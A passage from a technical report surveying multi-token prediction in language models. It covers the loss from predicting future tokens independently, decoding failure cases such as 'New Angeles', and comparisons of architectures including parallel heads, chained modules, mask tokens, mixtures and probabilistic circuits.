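Here p_i is the true marginal, q_i is the head's prediction, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is the extra loss from using q_i in place of p_i. Better heads or more training can shrink the second part but not the first.

Changing the training data can lower C. In knowledge distillation, for example, a translation model learns from a teacher model's single translation of each sentence instead of from varied human translations, which leaves fewer alternatives to mix up. Huang, Tao and colleagues found that one such method produced better translations than ordinary training, even though its perplexity on the original data was about ten times as high.

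Their example of two equally likely replies, "no problem" and "of course", shows how minimizing an independent model's loss can make its text less coherent. A model that predicts the exact marginals has an average loss of 2 bits, but half its samples are "no course" or "of problem". A model that gives "no" and "problem" probabilities of 0.99 each, and the other two words 0.01 each, has an average loss of 6.7 bits because it gives "of course" a very low probability, but 98% of its samples are valid replies.

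### How much real text loses

Asadov and colleagues estimated total correlation with masked diffusion models, which start from hidden tokens and fill in several at a time, predicting each one separately, as separate heads do. The researchers took passages from Wikipedia articles and Python programming problems and hid everything from a chosen point onwards. One pass gave the marginal entropies of the next four tokens. To estimate the joint entropy, they revealed the four positions one at a time in random order, sampled a token at each step, added up the entropies and averaged the totals from 64 such runs.

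The mean total correlation over four tokens was 4.9 bits for Dream-Coder 7B and 5.5 bits for LLaDA 8B, both base versions. A total correlation of 5 bits means that exact marginals would typically give the true continuation about 1/32 of the probability that the joint distribution gives it. For eight tokens the means were 16.0 and 18.3 bits, more than three times as high. When the models were also given the text after the gap, the four-token means fell to 1.7 and 1.8 bits.

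These estimates are probably somewhat low. A masked diffusion model's predictions in different orders may not be consistent with a single joint distribution, and the estimate equals the total correlation exactly only when they are. On a subset of the passages, a more direct measurement of how much information is lost by filling in tokens together gave values a median of 0.4 to 1.1 bits higher for these two models when all later text was hidden.

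In translation, the dependencies between words clearly affect quality. Huang, Tao and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one that predicted all the words independently, using BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations. On a standard English–German dataset, the ordinary model scored 27.1 and the independent one 11.8. On an artificial dataset with a much lower total correlation, they scored 27.0 and 26.6.

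### Sampling and greedy decoding

Greedy decoding often avoids the problem because it uses only the top token at each position. If "New York" has a probability of 0.6 and "Los Angeles" 0.4, "New" and "York" have the highest exact marginals, so greedy decoding outputs "New York". Sampling each position separately can also select the less likely tokens, and it produces an invalid pair 48% of the time.

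But greedy decoding can also fail once there are three continuations. Suppose "Los Angeles" has a probability of 0.4, and "New York" and "New Orleans" have 0.3 each. "New" is the most likely first token, at 0.6, and "Angeles" is the most likely second token, at 0.4. Taking the top token at each position gives "New Angeles", which never occurs. An ordinary model that decodes greedily would also start with "New", but its next token would be either "York" or "Orleans".

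When there are only two possible continuations and they differ at every position, greedy decoding can mix them only if their probabilities are tied or the marginals are inexact. This applies to "Cretoria" and to an example in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), where the answer is either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars" and separate predictions make "Harry Wars" the most likely output. Exact marginals would give "Harry" and "Potter" the same probability, so "Harry Wars" could at most tie with the real titles. In practice, small errors at each position are enough to break such a tie in favor of the mixture.

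High confidence gives a guarantee. Kasa, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-dLLM++*, consider n positions whose top tokens each have probability c. The chance that at least one of these tokens is wrong is at most n(1 − c), so the greedy sequence has a probability of at least 1 − n(1 − c). Any other sequence differs at some position and has a probability of at most 1 − c. The greedy sequence must therefore be the likeliest if

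$$c > \frac{n}{n+1}$$

which means more than 2/3 for two tokens and 0.8 for four. They also prove a guarantee based on total correlation, but it can never apply when the total correlation is above 0.72 bits, far less than the averages of about 5 bits that Asadov and colleagues measured for four tokens.

*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which a model must copy a list of n items but replace one, chosen at random, with the letter F. At each position, the original item is correct with probability (n − 1)/n, just below the confidence threshold of n/(n + 1). For any list of three or more items, greedy decoding in one step keeps every item and always fails. Independent sampling replaces exactly one item about 37% of the time on long lists. Kang and colleagues confirmed both results with a fine-tuned LLaDA model. Treating positions as independent usually harms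 sampling more than greedy decoding, but this task is an exception. Its total correlation stays below 1.44 bits however long the list is, so a modest total correlation does not make greedy decoding safe.

### Computing the marginals from an ordinary model

An ordinary next-token model already determines the marginals, but computing them takes many passes. In *On Multi-Token Prediction for Efficient LLM Inference*, Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025) calculated the distribution of the second token (n = 2) by running the model once for each candidate first token, added to the end of the text, and averaging the predictions, weighted by the probability of each first token. To limit the work, they used only the most likely first tokens that together made up 99% of the probability.

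A prediction counted as correct if the reference token was among the five most likely. Across the Pythia and Llama 3 model families, accuracy rose with model size and was higher for translation than for open-ended text. The paper suggests that larger models do better because they concentrate their probability on fewer first tokens, which leaves fewer possibilities to average over. This would also explain the higher accuracy on translation, where the source sentence narrows down what comes next. The comparison used only ten texts per task and 20 tokens from each, so small differences between models mean little.

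Mehra and colleagues then trained heads to predict the second token directly, on German-to-English translation. Each head was a single layer with the same structure as the model's last one, and the head for the second token started from random weights. In one version the trunk stayed frozen, and in others they trained it together with the heads. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original models on the same task and computed the marginals by averaging:

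| Model size | Averaging over first tokens | Head on frozen trunk | Best joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 68.2% | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| 1 billion | 73.0% | 59.0% | 62.3% |
| 1.4 billion | 76.0% | 57.3% | 64.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 77.7% | 60.7% | 66.7% |

Joint training helped at every size but never matched averaging. It also lowered next-token accuracy by 0.1 to 5.6 percentage points compared with the frozen trunk. With 1,000 test predictions per model, the gap between joint training and averaging is too large to be noise, but many of the differences between joint training methods could be noise.

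Mehra and colleagues attribute the difficulty to specialization. In large models, the intermediate layers already produce something close to the final next-token prediction, so they have probably discarded information that a second head would need. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate specialization as the cause. Averaging runs the whole model again for every candidate first token, whereas a head uses one extra layer and a single pass. The trunk was also frozen, so it couldn't adapt to translation, unlike the fine-tuned models used for averaging.

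All of these methods estimate marginals, so the gaps in the table come from the second part of the excess loss, the errors in the individual predictions. Even perfect averaging would not change the total correlation.

### Dependence between blocks

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, locate the loss elsewhere. They divide an answer into M blocks of several tokens and compare the uncertainty of the blocks taken one by one with that of the whole answer. If T_m is block m of the reference answer and X is the prompt, the difference is

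$$\Delta = \sum_{m=1}^{M} H(T_m \mid X) - H(T_1,\dots,T_M \mid X)$$

This is also a total correlation, but between whole blocks. It measures how much the blocks of the reference answer depend on each other. It leaves out the dependence between tokens inside a block, and ignoring that dependence produces errors like "New Angeles".

Δ is a poor explanation of what multi-token prediction loses. A model that writes one block after another can read its earlier blocks, so it can account for the dependence between them. Δ is largest when each block is a single token, as in ordinary next-token prediction, even though such a model can represent the joint distribution exactly. Jiang and colleagues' theorem establishes that Δ doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so no training method can reduce it.

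Dual-MTP addresses a more practical problem, which is that errors accumulate when a model continues from its own imperfect output. It trains the same heads on the same targets twice, once with the full preceding text and once with random parts of it hidden. The hope is that heads trained on incomplete text will also cope better with text that contains mistakes. No text is hidden during generation, but a training epoch takes 1.26 to 1.50 times as long.

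Dual-MTP was tested on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and a lookahead of four. Averaged over two mathematics and four language-understanding tasks, it beat ordinary multi-token fine-tuning on four models, by 0.18 to 2.46 points, and lost by 0.16 on the fifth. The largest gain came entirely from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score rose from 54.8 to 70.3. On the other five tasks, that model did slightly worse on average. In tests of two models with one to five extra heads, Dual-MTP was more accurate on grade-school mathematics in only three of ten comparisons.

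On the mathematics tasks, Dual-MTP generated text 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast as ordinary decoding. Medusa was faster in all ten settings but less accurate. These speeds depend on a lenient check that keeps a drafted token if it is among the full model's five most likely tokens. In a separate test on competition mathematics, one Dual-MTP model solved 67.7% of problems at 1.41 times the ordinary speed when the check accepted only the full model's most likely token. With the lenient check, its speed rose to 1.52 times, but it solved only 59.1%.

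## Ways to build the extra predictions into a model

Designs for predicting the token x_{t+i} differ mainly in whether the prediction can use the intermediate tokens, x_{t+1} to x_{t+i−1}, in addition to the text up to x_t. A model that uses only the text up to x_t can at best learn the marginal distribution of x_{t+i} given that text. Adding the intermediate tokens lets it learn the distribution of x_{t+i} given all earlier tokens, which is one factor of the chain rule, but the model then has to generate those tokens first, which brings back some of the step-by-step work that multi-token prediction is supposed to avoid.

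The loss has much the same form in most designs. In this report's notation, Teoh writes it as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_1 + \frac{\lambda}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\mathcal{L}_i$$

where L₁ is the ordinary next-token loss, L_i is the cross-entropy loss for the token i steps ahead, and λ sets the weight of the extra predictions.

### Parallel heads

In the simplest design, every prediction uses only the text up to x_t. *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models* (Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit, 2018) starts with a trained translation model and inserts one wide feed-forward layer between the trunk and the unembedding matrix. This layer outputs n vectors. The model adds each vector to the trunk's original output, and the same unembedding matrix turns each sum into V logits.

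Training with all n sets of logits took too much memory, so Stern and colleagues used the loss of one randomly chosen head for each batch. On average this gives the same gradient as the mean of all n losses, but each step is noisier. Gloeckle and colleagues later avoided the memory problem by running the heads one after another.

To generate text, the model repeats three steps:

1. Predict the next n tokens, one with each head.
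2. Check each of them against the token that the next-token head would choose after the preceding ones.
3. Keep the tokens up to the first mismatch and discard the rest.

In the paper's example, the heads predict "in", "the" and "bus". The next-token head predicts "car" after "in the", so the model keeps only "in the". The output is the same as with greedy decoding. Checking and predicting would normally take two passes per block, but one pass can do both if all n heads run at every position being checked. The predictions for the next block are then ready wherever the check stops. This reduces the minimum number of passes for m tokens from 2m/n to about m/n + 1.

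Stern and colleagues tried their heads on English–German translation, with the original model either frozen or fine-tuned. They also compared human translations as training data with translations written by another model. With n = 8, the number of tokens per pass and the BLEU score were:

| | Human translations | Model-written translations |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1.76 tokens, BLEU 25.82 | 1.91 tokens, BLEU 26.25 |
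| Fine-tuned model | 3.01 tokens, BLEU 24.27 | 4.69 tokens, BLEU 26.11 |

Tokens per pass include the next-token head's own token, so the accepted length is one lower. With n = 1, the scores were 26.00 and 26.41. On the frozen model, going from four heads to ten made almost no difference, which suggests that the trunk's final vector contained little usable information about distant words. Fine-tuning made the additional heads useful but lowered quality when the model was trained on human translations. Training on model-written translations, a form of knowledge distillation, avoided most of this loss.

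*ProphetNet* (2020) made predicting several tokens part of pretraining, again in a model that maps an input text to an output text. It adds n prediction streams to the decoder. According to *Abstractive and mixed summarization for long-single documents* (2020), stream i attends to the hidden vectors of the main stream and predicts the token i steps ahead. Users can return to ordinary next-token prediction for fine-tuning and generation. Gloeckle and colleagues point out that this design replicates much of the model's computation n times, which makes it hard to compare with an ordinary model trained with the same compute.

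Medusa (2024) went back to adding heads to finished models. Its heads are simple feed-forward layers, and each proposes several candidates, so the full model can check a branching tree of continuations in one pass. Medusa's heads add about 400 million parameters to a Llama model with 3 billion, according to *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (Goel, Gagrani and colleagues, 2026).

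Gloeckle and colleagues trained their models from scratch with all heads in place. If f_s is the trunk, f_i the transformer layer that makes up head i, and W the unembedding matrix shared by all heads, the prediction is

$$p(x_{t+i}\mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W f_i(f_s(x_{\le t}))\big)$$

The loss is the unweighted sum of the n cross-entropies, so the next token and the fourth count equally. Each head is a transformer layer, so it can attend to the trunk's vectors for the whole preceding text. Gradients from all n losses flow into the trunk, so it can learn to produce features that are useful to the later heads.

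The same paper also tests stacked heads. In the causal version, head i takes the output vector of head i − 1 as its input. The anticausal version reverses the order, starting with the most distant prediction. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the causal version solved 31.9% at the first attempt, compared with 33.8% for parallel heads and 30.0% for next-token training. The causal version doesn't restore the dependencies between tokens, because the vector that one head passes to the next depends only on the text up to x_t, not on the token that the model goes on to choose. The predictions are still marginals, so sampling from them can still produce mismatched pairs such as "New Angeles".

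*DynaMo* (2024) tries to repair the joint distribution afterwards. It adds two transformer layers as extra heads to finished Pythia models (n = 3) and multiplies the heads' probabilities by a correction based on token counts in the training data, written here with a hat:

$$p(x_{t+1},\dots,x_{t+n}\mid x_{\le t}) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_{t+i}\mid x_{\le t}) \cdot \frac{\hat p(x_{t+1},\dots,x_{t+n})}{\prod_{i=1}^{n} \hat p(x_{t+i})}$$

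If "New Angeles" never occurs in the data, the correction sets its probability to zero. However, the counts don't depend on the text so far, so the correction can distort the probabilities of valid pairs. Suppose "York" occurs only after "New", "Angeles" occurs only after "Los", and "New" is ten times as common as "Los". The correction factor is then ten times as large for "Los Angeles" as for "New York". In a context where the two cities are equally likely, the corrected model gives Los Angeles a probability of 91%.

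If no combination of three tokens is probable enough, DynaMo falls back to two tokens or one. Its 7.3-billion-parameter model matched the original Pythia model's quality in the paper's tests and generated text 2.57 times as fast, without using the full model to check the predictions.

### Chained modules

DeepSeek (2024), in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, describes modules that do receive the intermediate tokens. The next-token head works as usual on the trunk's vector at position t, here written h_t⁰. The first module then predicts x_{t+2} as follows:

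1. Look up the embedding of x_{t+1}, the vector that represents this token at the model's input. The module uses the main model's embedding table.
2. Rescale h_t⁰ and the embedding to a standard size with an operation called RMSNorm, and join them into one vector of length 2d.
3. Multiply by a d-by-2d matrix M₁ to get back to width d.
4. Run one transformer block over the resulting vectors. At position t, the block can attend to all earlier positions.
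5. Apply the main model's output head and softmax to get the probabilities for x_{t+2}.

For any number of modules, module k takes the output of module k − 1 together with the embedding of x_{t+k}, and predicts x_{t+k+1}:

$$h_t'^{\,k} = M_k\,[\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_t^{k-1});\ \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Emb}(x_{t+k}))]$$

$$h_{1:T-k}^{k} = \mathrm{TRM}_k(h_{1:T-k}'^{\,k}), \qquad p(x_{t+k+1}) = \mathrm{OutHead}(h_t^k)$$

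TRM_k is the module's transformer block, and T is the length of the training text. The module leaves out the last k positions because their input tokens or targets lie beyond the end of the text.

In the example from Jurafsky and Martin, the trunk reaches "for" and the next-token head predicts "all". The module combines the vector at "for" with the embedding of "all" and predicts "the". It therefore has the same text available as the next-token head one position later, but "all" has passed through only one transformer block instead of the main model's 61 layers.

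The equations allow any number of modules, but DeepSeek-V3 has one. DeepSeek's depth D counts only the additional tokens, so D = 1 corresponds to n = 2. The weight λ was 0.3 for the first 10 trillion training tokens and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion. At a width of 7,168, the matrix M₁ has about 103 million parameters. Sharing the output head avoids a second unembedding matrix, which would have about 900 million parameters for a vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens.

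In training, the module always receives the true x_{t+1}, which is another case of teacher forcing. During generation, it receives the token the model has just chosen. The module can therefore learn that "York" follows "New", but it can't start until the model has chosen "New". With several modules, each would have to wait for the one before it.

DeepSeek added the module mainly to improve next-token prediction, and it reports gains on most benchmarks even with the module discarded. Users can also keep the module to draft tokens. EAGLE, a drafting method with a similar chain of predictions, was designed mainly for speed.

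Chained modules have become the usual choice for large models. Besides Nemotron 3 and Kimi K3, Teoh lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and models from Qwen, LongCat, Ling, Xiaomi and MiniMax as using them. The list does not give each model's lookahead, so it does not show that long chains are common. Models can also differ in their training targets. Teoh notes that Nemotron 3 Ultra has an additional training phase that pulls the extra predictions toward the model's own next-token distribution, which should make its drafts pass the check more often.

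### Placeholder tokens

Heads and modules start from the trunk's final vector, which Mehra and colleagues suspect has lost information about later tokens. Another option is to add placeholder tokens to the input and train the model to predict future tokens at their positions. A placeholder passes through every layer of the trunk and can collect information about the text at each one.

In *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers*, Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025) call their placeholders register tokens and their method MuToR. During training, they insert a register after each token x_t and have it predict x_{t+d}. They draw the distance d at random for each training text, from 1 up to a maximum that corresponds to the lookahead n. All registers share one learned embedding. A register's position number indicates how far ahead to predict. It is t + d − 1, the position from which an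 ordinary model would predict x_{t+d}.

An attention mask lets each register attend to the real tokens before it but not to other registers. Real tokens can't attend to registers at all, so the next-token predictions are the same with or without them. The loss is a weighted average of the next-token loss and the register loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-a)\,\mathcal{L}_1 - a\sum_t \log p(x_{t+d}\mid x_{\le t}, r_d)$$

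The registers learn marginals, but this can't produce incoherent text because the registers are discarded after training. They affect the final model only through the shared weights. To predict x_{t+d}, a register uses the vectors of the preceding real tokens, and the gradient of its loss changes the weights that produce those vectors.

MuToR was designed for fine-tuning. For Gemma 2B it adds about 2,000 parameters at any lookahead, compared with 110 million for each extra parallel head. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Gemma 2B solved 42.1% of its grade-school mathematics problems with registers, 40.7% with the best number of parallel heads and 38.9% with next-token training. The gain was only 0.3 points for Llama 3 8B with the largest training set. Registers roughly double the length of the training text, but training the other models for longer did not close the gap. Longer lookahead isn't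 always better. On GSM8K's own training set, registers predicting up to six tokens ahead scored 39.9%, slightly below parallel heads with the same lookahead.

Samragh, Kundu and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *Your LLM Knows the Future*, use placeholder tokens to speed up generation. In one example, they gave an ordinary model the question "what is two plus two?" followed by placeholders. At each placeholder, the correct token of the later answer was among the model's 200 highest logits. Training with special mask tokens moved the correct tokens into the top ten. The example illustrates how the method brings out predictions that the model can already nearly make, though one easy question shows little about text in general.

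Their model appends eight mask tokens to the text. The last real token predicts x_{t+1} as usual and the masks predict the eight tokens after it, so n = 9. To leave the next-token predictions untouched, they use a gated version of LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by adding a pair of small matrices A and B to each large weight matrix. For an input x at a given position, the output is

$$y = Wx + g \cdot ABx$$

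Here W is the layer's frozen weight matrix, and the gate g is 1 at mask positions and 0 at real tokens. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the paper's rank of 128, A and B together have about 1 million parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W. Ordinary LoRA, which has no gate, sharply reduced the model's accuracy on a science benchmark. With the gate, only the original model's weights act on real tokens. However, A and B can't be merged into W after training, so they have to stay separate during generation.

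The mask positions alone would give separate predictions. A small two-layer network, called the sampler, adds some dependence between them. It combines the trunk's vector at mask position i, called z_i here, with the embedding of the token just chosen:

$$p(x_{t+i}\mid x_{\le t}, x_{t+i-1}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_u\,\mathrm{MLP}([\mathrm{Emb}(x_{t+i-1});\ z_i])\big)$$

W_u is the unembedding matrix and MLP is the two-layer network. The sampler can prevent "New Angeles", since "New" is part of its input when it chooses the second word. But its input includes only the most recent sampled token. Suppose a text is equally likely to continue with "salt and pepper" or "fish and chips". In both cases, the sampler's input for the third word is "and" plus a vector that depends only on the text before the phrase, so half of its samples would be "salt and chips" or "fish and pepper". The full model's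 check would reject them, so the errors would slow generation but not reduce quality.

Training uses one cross-entropy loss for the predictions with the sampler and another for those without it. A third loss pulls the vector at each mask position toward the vector the frozen model computes for the same prediction when given the true preceding tokens. This makes the drafts more likely to pass the check.

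During generation, Samragh and colleagues put eight masks after every drafted token, so that new predictions are ready wherever the check stops. This takes 64 masks per pass. If the masks were only at the end of the drafts, rejecting one draft would leave their predictions based on wrong text, and the model would have to start drafting again.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned in this way averaged 3.17 tokens per pass over 13 benchmarks. It reached 5.35 on programming problems but only 1.91 on questions about obscure facts. The paper describes these figures as speedups, but they measure tokens per pass, and each pass has to process more than 70 positions instead of one, so the real gain in speed must be smaller. In experiments with smaller adapters, the model drafted reasonably well even at rank 1, where A and B are a single column and a single row, and adding the sampler helped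 more than raising the rank. This supports the claim that the original model already contains much of the required information.

Goel and colleagues get extra predictions from a frozen model without training anything. Their mask token starts as the average of the embeddings in the prompt. After each new token, they move it a tenth of the way toward that token's embedding. The model processes the masks as if they were text, and the most likely tokens at the mask positions become drafts. Because the drafts often repeat the preceding token, the method replaces such repeats with the next most likely candidate.

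The method works because the trunk gradually makes the mask's vector resemble that of the real token that belongs there. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the cosine similarity between the two vectors rose in the later layers, to about 0.45 for drafts that passed the check and 0.35 for those that failed. (A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.) With a lookahead of only two or three tokens, the method reduced the number of passes by up to 42%. Throughput on Llama 3.1 8B rose by up to 26%. This gain is much smaller than Samragh and colleagues' tokens per pass would suggest for a trained model, but the method adds no parameters and works on an unmodified model.

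### Joint prediction through a narrow module

Chained modules can represent the dependencies between tokens, but they may do little to improve the trunk. Once a module has the true x_{t+1}, predicting x_{t+2} is ordinary next-token prediction, one position later. If the module can also attend to the whole preceding text, it can make this prediction itself, and the loss falls even if h_t, the trunk's vector at position t, contains nothing about x_{t+2}. Ahn, Lamb and Langford (2025) raise this objection to DeepSeek's design in *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens*.

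They illustrate the problem with a sequence of seven bits. The first four are random. If the fourth is 1, the last three repeat the first three, and if it is 0, they are the first three with every bit flipped. Consider a model that has read three bits and predicts the next four:

- For parallel heads, each of the four bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because everything depends on the unknown fourth bit. The heads reach their lowest possible loss with a constant prediction, and h₃ doesn't need to contain the first three bits.
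- A chained module that receives the true fourth bit can work out the rest. But it can find the first three bits by attending to the earlier positions, so again h₃ need not contain them.
- If a module receives the fourth bit and h₃ but can't attend to the earlier text, it can predict the last three bits only if h₃ contains the first three.

Ahn and colleagues built the third kind of module and call the method joint multi-token prediction (JTP). To predict x_{t+i}, it first adds a scaled copy of h_t to the embedding of each token from x_t to x_{t+i−1}:

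$$h_t^{(j)} = \gamma\,h_t + \mathrm{Emb}(x_{t+j}), \qquad j = 0,\dots,i-1$$

A single attention layer processes these i vectors, the module adds the result to h_t, and an output head turns the sum into logits. The extra loss is the average over the future tokens of

$$-\log p(x_{t+i}\mid h_t, x_{t+1},\dots,x_{t+i-1})$$

This is a factor of the chain rule, with h_t in place of the text up to x_t. The module can get information about that text, apart from its last token, only through h_t. The module is also too small to do much computation itself.

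They tested the method on a path-finding task from Bachmann and Nagarajan. The input lists the edges of a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from a central node, and names the node at the end of one arm. The model must write the path from the center to that node. The first step is hard because every arm starts at the center. Each later node is easy to look up in the edge list if the previous one is known, and teacher forcing encourages this shortcut.

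In tests with small transformers trained from scratch, JTP solved graphs with two arms of five or ten nodes each and graphs with five arms of five nodes each. Parallel heads solved only the smallest of these graphs, and DeepSeek's chained modules also did worse than JTP. On graphs with seven arms of seven nodes each, JTP did not reach full accuracy within 20,000 training steps. JTP's module increased the model's size from 10.7 to 11.3 million parameters, regardless of the lookahead. With n = 9, the model had 16.0 million parameters with parallel heads and 17.8 million with chained modules.

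These results are weaker evidence for joint prediction than they look. The edge list and the end node determine the whole path, so the total correlation is zero and exact marginals would solve the task. Parallel heads failed because training did not find those marginals. Gerontopoulos and colleagues report that MuToR also solves star graphs, although its registers predict marginals. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, GPT-2 Large, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but MuToR's success does show that a joint target isn't necessary. JTP's success supports the narrower claim that how gradients reach the trunk matters.

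The module did not improve next-token prediction on ordinary text. In a model with 162 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens, next-token loss rose from 3.062 to 3.100 with n = 2 and to 3.119 with n = 5, where perplexity rose from 21.4 to 22.6. Ahn and colleagues describe this experiment as a sanity check and did not adapt the module to language modeling.

### The designs side by side

The steps in this table are those needed to draft the tokens after x_{t+1}, not counting the full model's check.

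| Design | What the prediction of x_{t+i} can use | Added parameters | Sequential steps to draft | Use in generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel heads (Stern and colleagues, Gloeckle and colleagues) | Text up to x_t | A wide feed-forward layer, or one transformer layer per extra token (taken from the trunk in the second case) | One, with all heads in parallel | Discard or draft |
| Chained modules (DeepSeek) | Text up to x_{t+i−1} | One transformer block and one d-by-2d matrix per extra token | One module after another | Discard or draft |
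| Registers (Gerontopoulos and colleagues) | Text up to x_t | One embedding | None, as it does not draft | Discard |
| Trained masks (Samragh and colleagues) | Text up to x_t and the token x_{t+i−1} | Low-rank adapters and a two-layer sampler | One pass for all masks, then one sampler step per token | Draft |
| Untrained masks (Goel and colleagues) | Text up to x_t | None | One pass for all masks | Draft |
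| Narrow module (Ahn and colleagues) | h_t and the tokens x_t to x_{t+i−1} | One attention layer for any lookahead | One module step per token, though the paper does not test drafting | Discard |

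## Compact ways to represent the joint distribution

Chained modules capture the dependencies between future tokens by predicting each token only after the previous one. A model can also describe the whole joint distribution at once, if the description is far shorter than a list of V^n probabilities. Mixtures and related methods do this by combining many sets of predictions, each of which treats the tokens separately. Another approach feeds the random numbers used for sampling into the model, so the model doesn't need to output the joint distribution.

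### Mixtures of separate predictions

Basharin and colleagues combine r sets of separate predictions:

$$p(x_{t+1},\dots,x_{t+n}\mid x_{\le t}) \approx \sum_{a=1}^{r} w_a \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_a(x_{t+i}\mid x_{\le t})$$

Each of the r components has its own softmax over the vocabulary at every position. The weights w_a add up to 1 and, like the predictions, depend on the text so far. To sample from the mixture, one can pick component a with probability w_a and then draw all n tokens from it independently. Because the tokens all come from the same component, the mixture can represent dependencies between them. With V = 32,000, n = 4 and r = 2, the model outputs about 256,000 numbers, compared with about 10¹⁸ for the full joint distribution.

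Independent heads are the case r = 1. Two components can reproduce the New York example exactly. One gives "New" and "York" a probability of 1, the other does the same for "Los" and "Angeles", and each has a weight of one half. "New Angeles" has zero probability because both words must come from the same component.

Other dependencies need far more components. Suppose the first token is equally likely to be any of the V vocabulary entries, and the second always repeats it. The joint distribution is then a V-by-V matrix with 1/V on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which has rank V. Each mixture component is a rank-1 matrix, and a sum of r such matrices has rank at most r, so an exact mixture needs V components. With only r components, the best approximation divides the vocabulary into r equal groups, one per component, and recovers log₂ r bits of the total correlation. For V = 32,000 and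 r = 32, that is 5 of about 15 bits.

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the whole mixture gives to the true tokens. When Basharin and colleagues did only this, one component came to dominate the others. They added a penalty on uneven use:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \sum_{a=1}^{r}\left(\frac{n_a}{N}-\frac{1}{r}\right)^2$$

Here n_a/N is the share of training positions at which component a has the largest weight. With a very small penalty, an eight-component model did no better than independent heads, and too large a penalty slowed training. Grivas and colleagues later trained mixtures of up to 128 components without such a penalty. They started from a model that already had good independent heads, which may explain the difference.

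In Basharin and colleagues' tests on a model with 56 million parameters, the average number of accepted draft tokens rose from 1.67 with one mixture component to 2.15 with eight, although five components gave the fastest generation. The next-token loss hardly changed, so the mixture improved the drafts but not the model itself. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, two components worked best, with 1.96 accepted tokens compared with 1.58 for one and 1.85 for four. The two-component model took 28.9 seconds on a test that took 43.8 seconds without drafting, a 34% reduction, though the paper reports 44%.

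Going from one component to four nearly doubled the larger model's parameters, from 0.98 to 1.9 billion, because of the extra matrices. To add fewer parameters to pretrained models, Basharin and colleagues keep the original unembedding matrix and give each component only a much smaller d-by-d matrix at each position. When they trained only a head of this kind on a pretrained model with 1.8 billion parameters, four components raised the number of accepted tokens from 2.10 to 2.38.

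### Probabilistic circuits

Grivas and colleagues treat mixtures as the simplest members of a larger family called probabilistic circuits, which build a joint distribution from three kinds of unit:

- An input unit holds the probabilities of the V tokens at one position.
- A product unit multiplies distributions over different positions, which makes those positions independent of each other.
- A sum unit takes a weighted average of distributions over the same positions.

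With these rules, one pass through the circuit computes the exact probability of any sequence. Sampling runs the other way, from the output down to the input units. At each sum unit the program picks one branch at random, at each product unit it follows all branches, and at each input unit it draws a token. For a mixture, the program chooses a component and then draws all tokens at once. Basharin and colleagues sample from the same distribution more slowly, by drawing one token at a time and updating the component weights after each.

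A single mixture has only one hidden choice for the whole window. Suppose a four-token window contains two unrelated choices, each between two possible two-word names. The mixture needs a component for each of the four combinations, and with more such choices the number of components grows exponentially. A hidden Markov model avoids this by giving each position its own hidden state z_i, which takes one of r values:

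$$\sum_{z_1,\dots,z_n} q(z_1)\,q(x_{t+1}\mid z_1)\prod_{i=2}^{n} q(z_i\mid z_{i-1})\,q(x_{t+i}\mid z_i)$$

All these probabilities also depend on the text so far. Two states are now enough for any number of two-way choices, because the state can stay the same within a name and change at random when the next name begins. The sum has r^n terms, but the circuit computes it one position at a time, with about r² operations for each. The drawback is that sampling has to draw all n hidden states in order before it can draw the tokens in parallel.

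The third design arranges the hidden variables in a binary tree. The variable at the top covers the whole window, each of the two below it covers half, and so on down to single tokens. Each variable depends on the one above it, so all variables on the same level can be sampled in parallel. A 16-token window needs four levels of hidden variables, compared with a chain of 16 states in the hidden Markov model. However, the two neighbouring tokens on either side of the window's midpoint are linked only through the top of the tree.

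None of these circuits solves the copying problem. Every link between two tokens passes through a hidden variable with r values, so copying a token that could be any of V entries still requires r = V. This restriction matters less for bytes because the vocabulary is small.

### Tests on byte-level models

Grivas and colleagues tested the circuits on EvaByte, a model with 6.5 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 320 (the 256 bytes and some special symbols). Its developers pretrained it to predict eight bytes separately. The circuits draft the bytes and EvaByte's next-byte head checks them, so the text follows the same distribution as ordinary sampling. The circuit also drafts the next byte, so up to n bytes can pass each check.

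With an eight-byte window, the average number of accepted bytes rose from 5.19 for independent predictions to 5.88 for a mixture of 32 components and 6.02 for a mixture of 128. Throughput peaked at 32 components, with 191 bytes per second compared with 176 for independent predictions and 182 for 128 components. The larger mixture's extra computation took more time than its slightly better drafts saved. The best size also depends on the hardware, and 64 components were fastest on the cheaper RTX 3090 GPU.

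Grivas and colleagues then compared all four designs, with r = 32 for the circuits that have hidden variables:

| Design | Accepted bytes, n = 8 | Bytes per second, n = 8 | Accepted bytes, n = 16 | Bytes per second, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.19 | 176 | 5.34 | 176 |
| Mixture | 5.88 | 191 | 6.18 | 189 |
| Hidden Markov model | 6.02 | 169 | 6.93 | 168 |
| Binary tree | 6.02 | 189 | 6.76 | 199 |

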